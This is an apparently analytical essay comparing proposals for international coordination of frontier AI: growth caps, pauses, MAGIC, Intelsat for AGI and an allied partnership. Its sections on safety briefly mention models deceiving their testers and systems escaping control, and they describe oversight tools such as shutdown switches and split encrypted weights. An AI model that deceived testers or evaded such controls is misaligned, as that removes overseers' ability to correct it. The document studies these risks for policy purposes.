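# International coordination of frontier AI development: a joint government project or a yearly limit on capability growth

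## What problem would coordination solve, and what are the two main proposals?

International coordination of frontier AI development means agreement among governments, and the companies they host, on who builds the most capable AI systems and how fast those systems improve. On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then among OpenAI's leaders, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement that outlines two ways to do this. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join (a joint project), or the parties could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year (a growth cap).

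The three authors proposed backing the growth cap with a new organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would oversee any effort above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a system. Companies might start on parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would continue without licences or audits. The authors did not give a figure for the yearly rate, explain how to measure it, or say who would belong to either arrangement.

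OpenAI argued against stopping the development of superintelligence because it expected enormous benefits and thought that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It said that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, the number of builders is growing, and a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Part of this argument also counts against OpenAI's second proposal, a yearly limit on capability growth, because falling costs and more builders would make the limit harder to enforce too. OpenAI could reply that enforcing a limit only requires monitoring the few most advanced efforts, at least for as long as reaching that level takes resources that are hard to hide.

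### The terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI that exists at a given time, including systems that a company uses only internally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the obvious example of frontier AI in the spring of 2023, but a model of the same strength would be far behind the frontier now. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and military planners at their own work would qualify, but a program that only beats every chess player would not. Definitions vary, and OpenAI used the term for systems "dramatically more capable" than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly on a par with people across cognitive work.

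Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that a chip that performs a quadrillion operations per second performs 86,400 quadrillion in a day. Ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days would therefore perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inference means running a model after training, for instance to answer a user's question. It matters here because, as Bengio and colleagues report, developers have made large gains in mathematics and software engineering by letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

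Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of how fast the price fell for running openly downloadable models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI, such as writing and testing the code for training a successor model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei names this automation as the main reason AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, so he is well placed to know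 but also has a stake in the matter.

### Why a developer that wants to go slower may still race

Suppose two developers, A and B, both believe that the field is moving too fast. If A slows down alone, it loses customers, researchers and influence over how people use the technology. It also remains exposed to whatever B builds, since a system that escapes control can harm everyone, not just its maker. States have an even stronger reason not to slow down alone, because their security depends on how their capabilities compare with their rivals'. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure every month its rival continues.

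The table shows the problem. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic argument.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

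An agreement without enforcement doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but inspections and penalties can. Suppose inspectors catch a racing party with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*. Racing is then worth 4 − *qF* against a rival that slows, and 2 − *qF* against a rival that races. Slowing is the better choice in both cases when *qF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2; if they catch nine in ten, it has to exceed about 1.1. The less reliable the detection, the harsher the penalty must be, and somebody must be willing to impose it on a powerful company or state.

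In a milder mechanism, the wronged party imposes no punishment and just resumes racing. This example uses yearly payoffs and assumes each party values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's. A party that keeps the deal gets 3 every year. A party that breaks it gets 4 a year until the other side notices, and 2 a year from then on. The cheater's discounted average payoff is 2.98 if the cheating goes undetected for three years, slightly less than the 3 from keeping the deal, but it rises to 3.18 if detection takes four years. So the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within three years. The calculation assumes that the cheater's head start never becomes decisive. If a short lead in superintelligence were enough for permanent dominance, the other side would resume racing too late for the threat to deter cheating.

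Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, develop a much fuller version. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero to full. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) and institutional readiness, and it rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, where each firm responds only to the current situation. If the danger is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the danger is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. Faster progress on safety also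 favours restraint. Hidden progress works against restraint, because a firm whose internal capabilities become visible only at deployment can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. This is the same as the three-year problem, and it is why a growth cap that covered only released products would be weak.

Two firms that already fear disaster enough might hold back without any treaty. People disagree about how well the prisoner's dilemma describes the real situation because they disagree about how much a winner would gain and how bad a race would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a table with the same ordering as the one above. They doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They also think racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, so they cut the payoff for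 mutual racing from 2 to 1. With these changes, racing is no better than slowing if the rival slows, but it is still better if the rival races, because slowing alone has a payoff of 0. The outcome therefore depends on what each side believes about the other.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches similar conclusions for two states. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers that the paper acknowledges are shaky. It then varies how much harm each state believes a loss of control would do. When that perceived harm is small compared with the prize, and especially when the two states are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome. When it is larger, both states would rather pause together, but each fears pausing alone. When it is larger still,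 each pauses whatever the other does. In an asymmetric case, the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up.

There is a dilemma only if the danger is large enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always choose the unsafe option do better than two who always choose the safe one, until the maximum risk of losing everything passes about 13%. Someone who puts the true risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could therefore agree on every step of the reasoning and still disagree about whether coordination solves anything.

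### What the time is for, and what it costs

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would shorten the time left for alignment research, draw money and people away from safety, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Coordination is meant to recover some of that time. Amodei thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He says the same proposal made little sense to him in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers had little to study.

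Securing models also takes time. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list protecting weights and algorithmic secrets among the problems that governments and companies have yet to solve. Public institutions are slower still. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly but evidence about risks arrives slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Slower growth would ease the dilemma without removing it. No one yet knows how much time is enough. Amodei speaks of a year or two, whereas the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*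 (2026).

Every year of delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Barnett and Scher, who favour a full halt, list slower benefits among its drawbacks. As a rough calculation, suppose that superintelligence would bring the same benefit every year and that a disaster would forfeit all of it. Someone who counts only the next fifty years would then break even on a year's delay if it lowered the chance of disaster by about two percentage points. This calculation understates the case for delay because it leaves out the lives a disaster would take. But it also treats a later patient's cure as making up for an earlier patient's death, which understates the harm of delay.

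Another objection, that the extra time might not be useful, seems to me too easily dismissed in this debate. Alignment research may depend on studying more capable systems and using them as researchers. If so, slowing frontier development also slows safety work, an argument Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out on behalf of those who want to race. Amodei answers that current models already offer more to learn from than researchers have absorbed. That is plausible for the next year or two but harder to believe for a fifteen-year delay.

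### Projects, caps, pauses and bans

Suppose a single score could measure capability at the frontier (whether anyone can construct a good one is a separate problem). The score is 100 today and would rise by 15 points a year if nobody intervened.

| Measure | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| Growth cap of 5 points a year | 105 | 110 | 115 |
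| One-off pause of one year | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| Permanent ban on further advance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety regulation only | up to 115 | up to 130 | up to 145 |
| Joint project | its members decide | its members decide | its members decide |

A pause delays capability growth for a fixed period, after which growth resumes at its old rate. The best-known example is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which called for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4 and, Roussel and colleagues note, drew over 30,000 signatures. A growth cap lowers the rate of growth and has no built-in end. Ordinary safety regulation, such as mandatory testing before release, sets conditions that each system must meet but doesn't limit how much more capable a system that passes can be than earlier ones.

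Proposals for a permanent ban are rarer than headlines suggest. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The Halt that Barnett and Scher want would last until the field has justified confidence that development can continue without risking catastrophe, which they think could take decades. A halt that long might be hard to distinguish from a permanent ban in practice. Supporters of pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without necessarily stopping it, tend to insist on the difference between slowing and stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation with speed limits.

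A growth cap can also apply to compute instead of capability. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggests that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but at the rate of algorithmic progress given above, the same amount of compute produces more capability each year.

A joint project differs from all of these because it settles who builds the most capable systems but not how fast. Its members could go slowly, or they could pool their chips and researchers and go faster than any of them would alone. They would also have to deal with outsiders, since OpenAI's 2023 proposal describes "many" current efforts joining, not all. If the project went slowly while an outside company or country did not, it would be in the position of the player in the first table who slows alone. It could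 try to stay so far ahead that outsiders did not matter, which would still be racing, or it could seek an agreement that limits them. The proposal presents the joint project and the growth cap as alternatives, but governments could adopt both, with a cap for everyone outside the project and the project doing whatever work they allow above it.

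## What forms could a joint government project take?

OpenAI's 2023 statement mentioned a joint project but did not design one. Other writers have since worked out three fairly complete designs. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single global institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explored a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes an "Intelsat for AGI", which takes its name and voting system from the organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong but includes them so that critics have something specific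 to correct.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state that signs the treaty | Nine founding countries; other governments and large companies may buy in | The US, democratic allies and AI companies |
| Are rival projects forbidden? | Yes, above a limit on training compute | Members need permission above a limit; outsiders who ignore it lose AI trade | Not at first; the partnership may absorb them later |
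| Who owns the models | Not specified | The organisation | Not specified |
| How votes are weighted | Not specified | By investment, with 52% for the US | The US decides after consulting the others |
| Where the computers stand | One secure site in a neutral country | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | In the US |
| Who benefits | All signatories, equitably | Investors, plus a reserved share for countries that comply | The US first and most, then allies and companies on negotiated terms |

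The most serious gap in the table is the lack of a voting rule for MAGIC, because votes would determine when the world's only advanced AI laboratory may build a more capable system.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model comes too late, since a system may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They say somebody must therefore watch each training run and be able to stop it. They conclude that all such runs should take place in one institution, with a moratorium everywhere else.

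Signatory states would enforce the moratorium by ordering cloud-computing providers to refuse any training run above a set size, which the paper suggests should be 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much, so the rule would have stopped any company from training another model like GPT-4, which was already on sale. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improve. States would also check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay out of the agreement or violate it.

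Researchers at MAGIC would begin with models about as strong as the best of 2023 and rebuild them with designs that people can interpret and keep within known bounds. They would move to stronger models only after proving the existing ones safe, and would stop if they could not. Their first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with general-purpose systems coming later. Unlike most joint projects, MAGIC therefore has a rule for how fast it may advance, but any advance depends on whether such proofs are possible. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs. If the proofs never came, MAGIC would amount to an indefinite halt on stronger models. Some supporters would accept that outcome, but a government that had joined for the economic benefits might not.

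Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign secrecy agreements backed by prison terms, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a host country like Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

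This secrecy is hard to reconcile with shared ownership of the results. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same capability from a much smaller opaque model, that would improve safety, but anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and get a dangerous jump in capability. The paper therefore proposes that MAGIC vet even its safety research before showing it to scientists from member states. As a compromise, it recommends opening the moratorium to many countries while restricting access to the laboratory, with recruits chosen for expertise, lack of conflicts of interest, security and a spread of nationalities. Most signatories would be promising not to build advanced AI in return for products from a laboratory whose work they could not see.

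Member states would get something in return for their promise. Sharing a cure or a scientific result with one more country costs almost nothing, so MAGIC could give its early discoveries to every member. A state with no AI industry would also gain some say over a technology that a few foreign companies now control. Sharing would become harder once general-purpose systems start to replace paid work, because the gains would then be profits made in particular places. The paper says that members must distribute these profits equitably but gives no formula for doing so.

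Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They imagine the United States and a few other countries passing national moratoria, which would then form the basis of a treaty. They also mention a looser version of the joint project, with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each set their own scientific direction. This would test more approaches to safety at once, but it would also create more sites to guard.

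*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, adds an emergency service. Regulators would watch for signs of catastrophic risk, alert MAGIC and national officials, and use a shutdown system to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would hold drills to measure how long this took. Miotti also describes a middle tier of models, below the moratorium limit but above a "danger threshold", which companies could develop if they first produced evidence of safety.

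### "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which states fund together because accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield sees the same pressure to share funding in AI. In 2024 he put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to rise about a thousandfold within a decade if trends held. But people use "CERN for AI" to mean very different institutions. Belfield lists a CERN for AI in general, for "AI for Good", for safety and for frontier AI.

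A laboratory for safety or public-interest research would give scientists from many countries shared computers, which they might use to study how to control AI systems or to apply existing methods to medicine. It would not need a ban on rivals, and it could publish most of its results and admit countries that distrust each other, as CERN does. But it would leave the race at the frontier mostly unchanged. Safety researchers need strong models to study, so the laboratory would have to persuade companies to grant access or train comparable models itself. Training them would make it a frontier developer, with the security problems that brings.

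Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN fails for a laboratory meant to build the most capable model, because CERN's work has little military use, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset that foreign intelligence services would try to steal. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor, as projects that control a technology by gathering the equipment in one place. ITER needs no law against copies, because its cost and complexity deter any single nation from building a second one. Several companies, by contrast, can already afford to build frontier AI, so a laboratory meant to be the only developer would need a ban on others.

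Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI" as well, although it combines safety research with a monopoly on advanced development. The label therefore gives very little information about a proposal. It is more useful to know whether the laboratory would train models more advanced than the companies' own, and whether the companies would have to stop.

American allies might also form a joint project without the United States. Belfield reports that in 2024 the European Commission was considering proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. He suggests this could become the core of such a project, which could combine chip-making from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a second-best choice for the allies, partly because the East Asian ones rely on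 American military protection, but thinks threatening it might help them get better terms from the United States.

### Intelsat's votes

Intelsat shows how a dominant country can share control of a technology without giving up the lead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. It wanted a success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement creating Intelsat, and by 1969 its satellites covered every continent.

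Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which the UK Foreign Office published in 1966, each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, owned the same percentage of the satellites and cast the same percentage of the votes. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%. Forecasts of telephone traffic determined the percentages, which favoured the United States because it made the most international calls.

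The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, as long as members with another 8.5% of the votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budgets and the larger contracts, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 percentage points, for a total of 73.5%. The United States and Britain together had only 69.4%, but adding France took them to 75.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the European members could block any of these decisions by voting together.

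The Europeans could delay a decision on satellites, budgets, contracts or launches, but not block it permanently. After sixty days, the extra requirement for most such decisions fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The treaty also capped the combined original shares of all later members at 17%. Even if newcomers took all of that and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, the United States would keep 50.6%. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's 2025 report.

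The other founders accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), took effect in 1973 and tied each member's investment to its use of the system. No member of the governing board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their votes. A country with 40% could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but they could still overrule it by the second route. The United States, which had near-control under the earlier terms, now needed at least three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

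Forethought's 2025 report concludes from this that a leading country may trade long-term influence for speed and early control. It does not settle whether the United States would make that trade again. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AGI might grow instead, and a country far ahead would have little reason to honour a promise to renegotiate.

### Intelsat for AGI

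The 2025 report did not settle who should belong to an AGI project or how many votes each member should have. Forethought's 2026 design proposes answers. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries could buy in later. Members would have to get approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and accept oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

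The design divides ownership as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, both governments and companies | 23% |

Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and companies that hold equity have no vote. Forethought classes the release of a new model as a major decision, along with the choice of contractor and the basic values that developers train into the model. A major decision needs two-thirds of the vote (66.7%) and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. If votes are counted as a share of all equity, the United States starts with 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points. Its eight partners hold 15 points together, which is just enough. If one partner with an average share of 1.9 points refuses, the coalition has 65.1%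 and needs the support of a country that bought in later.

The partners can therefore stop the United States from releasing the model. They can't force a release, or pass any other decision the United States opposes, because together they hold at most 48% of the vote. Routine decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make those alone.

This result depends heavily on how the voting rules are drafted. If companies bought the whole 23% and the countries in good standing received profits but no votes, only 67 points of equity would carry votes. If the rules then required two-thirds of the votes that members actually held, the United States would have 78% and could pass the test alone. Only the requirement for six founders would stop it from acting alone, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that requirement even though the main proposal includes it. Britain and Japan would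 therefore have more reason to negotiate for that requirement than for an extra point or two of equity.

Voting rules would do little to restrain a member that ignored them, and half of the computers would be in the United States. Forethought therefore suggests two other safeguards. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought doesn't say whether one country could use its switch alone. That would let a country as small as New Zealand halt the whole project, but requiring several countries to agree would make the switches a weaker defence against an American takeover. Even with encryption, the partners would need to trust the hardware in the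 data centres, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably kept below the training limit and did not attack members. It would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% of profits reserved for these countries would be split equally among them, and half by population. Any other non-member would lose all AI-related trade. The sovereignty promise may matter more than the money to a government that expects to be far weaker than the members, though that government would have no way to enforce the promise.

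Forethought's project would also move fast, at least at first. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project can slow down at the dangerous moments without losing its lead. MAGIC would start slowly and speed up only as its proofs of safety allowed.

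### The allied partnership and its supporting institutions

Belfield's partnership would give US allies less formal power. He considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by money, but expects the US government to resist all three for fear of deadlock or being outvoted. In the version he thinks more likely, the US government would make the decisions, and allies and companies would have a right to be told about them and to comment. Partners could object or withdraw.

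The threat to withdraw matters because the United States cannot easily replace what some allies supply. ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, are crucial to making advanced chips. An ally with nothing comparable to withhold would have little influence after joining. Under Intelsat for AGI, such an ally could vote no and remain a member.

Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme to CERN as a model. The United States leads the programme, a private company is the main contractor, and allies pay to take part. Each partner belongs to one of three tiers, which reflect how much it contributes, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for work, and how soon it gets the aircraft. Belfield also points out that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. If an AI project ran as late as the F-35, private developers might overtake it.

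He therefore proposes to begin with a pilot. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would pay for a bigger one, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. The US security services would guard the computers.

Three other institutions would accompany the partnership, and each could exist without it.

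The first is national laws on frontier AI. A company would notify its government before a large training run and, eventually, submit a safety case and obtain permission. It would also have to meet security standards, report how its data centres were used, and pass independent tests before releasing a model. An International AI Agency would check that countries' rules met a common standard, and would promote research and shared access. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. Finally, a Secure Chips Agreement would deny the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. Belfield compares this agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

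Access to chips gives companies and governments a reason to comply at every stage. A company that breaks its national rules can't get enough chips for a frontier model, and a country with inadequate rules can't import them. Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need large numbers of scarce chips. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, removed that need, the case for all four institutions would weaken.

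### A club of allies or a project with China

Belfield says that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of AI's military value and the risk of espionage. Hausenloy and colleagues would let the two countries sponsor MAGIC together. Under Forethought's proposal, China could not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse, but it could buy equity and vote like any other later member. Belfield includes Taiwan, while Forethought leaves it off the list of founders, despite its importance to chip-making, to make it easier for China to join.

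Membership on Forethought's terms would give China little. Even if China bought the whole 23% available to later members, the founders could outvote it, since together they hold 67% and a major decision needs 66.7%. It would have no part of the encrypted weights and no access to the shutdown switches. It would get a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but in return it would need approval for its largest training runs from an organisation in which the United States held most of the votes. I doubt a Chinese government would accept this unless it believed it had already lost the race.

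Intelsat, the international satellite organization, is a misleading precedent for a joint AI project that leaves some countries out. The United States kept the first Intelsat negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared Soviet delay. The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small and did no harm to Intelsat's members. A group of countries building AI together would have to outpace the countries it left out, deny them chips, or reach an agreement with them.

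A club has some advantages in such an agreement. Belfield argues that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project than from a purely American one, because the US would struggle to prepare an attack without its partners noticing. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run was due and what the risk assessments had found, and they could give China an edited version of this information. This seems right, but the arrangement would reassure China only about sudden, secret moves, and China might worry more about slowly and openly losing power to an American-led bloc.

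Admitting China as a full partner would deal with that worry, but it would expose each side's secrets to the other. MAGIC's distinction between the moratorium and the laboratory offers a way to reduce that exposure, since both powers could accept the limits on outside development while only selected scientists saw the most sensitive work. Each country would still have to shut down its own frontier developers, and would presumably want enough of its scientists inside the laboratory to know what the other country's scientists were learning there.

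### What joining would mean for a company

A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would probably have to change least if it joined a shared safety laboratory. The company could second researchers to the laboratory for a year or two, lend it models to study, and carry on with its business.

Under Intelsat for AGI, a company would join by winning a contract. The original Intelsat hired outside firms to build its satellites, and Forethought proposes that the new organisation do the same with AI. The choice of contractor would be a major decision, so the United States could not make it alone if the voting rules worked as intended. The winner would have far more computing power, but the organisation would own the models, and the company could sell them only if the members voted to allow it. Companies could also buy non-voting equity and receive a share of the profits. A company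 that lost the competition would continue building smaller models and would need a licence to exceed the training limit.

A contractor may be hard to replace. COMSAT managed Intelsat from the start, and although the permanent agreement ended that role, the transition lasted until 1979. A company that had trained several generations of a frontier model would know things about it that rival bidders did not, regardless of who owned the model under the treaty.

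The allied partnership would begin as a joint venture and might end as something close to a merger. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, since the government would have to either pay trillions of dollars for the companies or seize them and fight the lawsuits. During the pilot, companies would supply staff and expertise, share in the returns, and continue their own frontier work under national supervision. That separate work would end if the partnership later absorbed the remaining projects. Working conditions would change well before then. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in windowless rooms without their phones, need approval to travel to conferences, and answer questions about their finances and sex lives. Some sites exclude foreign citizens. He expects such rules to make it harder to recruit and keep researchers.

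MAGIC would not take in companies. Developers would have to give up training above the limit, though they could still sell narrow products such as medical imaging software, and Miotti's version would let them build mid-sized models under supervision. Their researchers could apply to MAGIC as individuals, but the non-compete clauses would make this a career change rather than a secondment. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether developers would receive compensation or who would take custody of the models they had already trained.

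## Would one joint project be safer than several competing ones?

The usual reason for replacing several frontier developers with one is safety. A single project would have no domestic rivals to race, its safety researchers could pool their work, there would be one site to protect from thieves instead of many, and one body could order a stop. Belfield compares his allied partnership with private development and with a purely American project. He ranks the partnership best for safety, legitimacy, peace, avoiding hostile races and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to the American project for security, and last for feasibility. These ranks are his own judgement and don't show how large the gaps are.

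By contrast, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging all Western AGI development would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very unclear. They disagree partly because Forethought mostly considers a project tied closely to the US government, while Belfield's project includes allies who could withdraw.

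### Less racing

Developers that merge stop competing for customers, which removes one reason to cut corners. How much safety this adds depends on what would happen without the merger. Regulation might already restrain competing companies, and Forethought points out that teams inside one project could still race each other. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

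A merger would also leave fewer projects that could cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one loses control is 9.6%, so a single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that. In practice the five would use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so their combined risk would be lower than 9.6%. A merged project with everyone's chips might also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and its risk might be well above 2%.

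A merged project would still have rivals outside it, mainly China if the project were Western. It could follow the Intelsat-style design and build a bigger lead first so that it could pause later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If pooling chips let the West advance 1.5 times as fast, its lead would grow by six months after a year, to thirteen months. It could then pause for thirteen months before China caught up at today's pace.

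But China might merge its own developers in response. If it also went 1.5 times as fast, the gap in capability would be the same as now, and China would close it in less than five months if the merged project then paused. With these invented speeds, if China sped up by more than about a third, the merger would leave less time for a pause than not merging. Forethought expects China to speed up and thinks it might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Belfield expects the allies to have a clear lead because they make nearly all the advanced chips. This part of the case for a merger therefore depends on China being unable to get enough chips to respond.

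### Pooled safety work

Rival companies keep many of their methods secret, so their safety teams may repeat each other's work. A joint project could give these teams the same models to work on and divide the problems between them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development and asks how to make that safer, without taking a position on whether it should happen. It recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research, because nobody knows which will work.

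All these teams would still answer to the same managers and study the same family of models. At present, if one company's model deceives its testers and another's does not, researchers can ask what the companies did differently. A single project could still make some of these comparisons by training two models in different ways, but that would use a lot of chips. If it settled on one alignment method with a hidden flaw, every leading model would have that flaw, and there would be no other developer of similar strength to notice it.

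A joint project would also have few outside critics. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. If the project recruited most of the people who do know the subject, few would be left to check its work. Secrecy makes this worse. Belfield partly blames secrecy for Cold War panics such as the American "missile gap", when officials armed against a Soviet lead that did not exist and few people could correct them.

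### One site to guard

A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several competing ones, and it could draw on the government's own protection. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security, and according to Belfield, no AI company met the third in 2024. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth level.

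Forethought accepts that merging the projects would make the models harder to steal, but adds that more people would try. One project holding all the West's best work would be a more valuable target, and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to guard than several small ones combined. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without a merger. Forethought thinks a merger would therefore do more to keep models away from ordinary thieves than from China, which already has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive.

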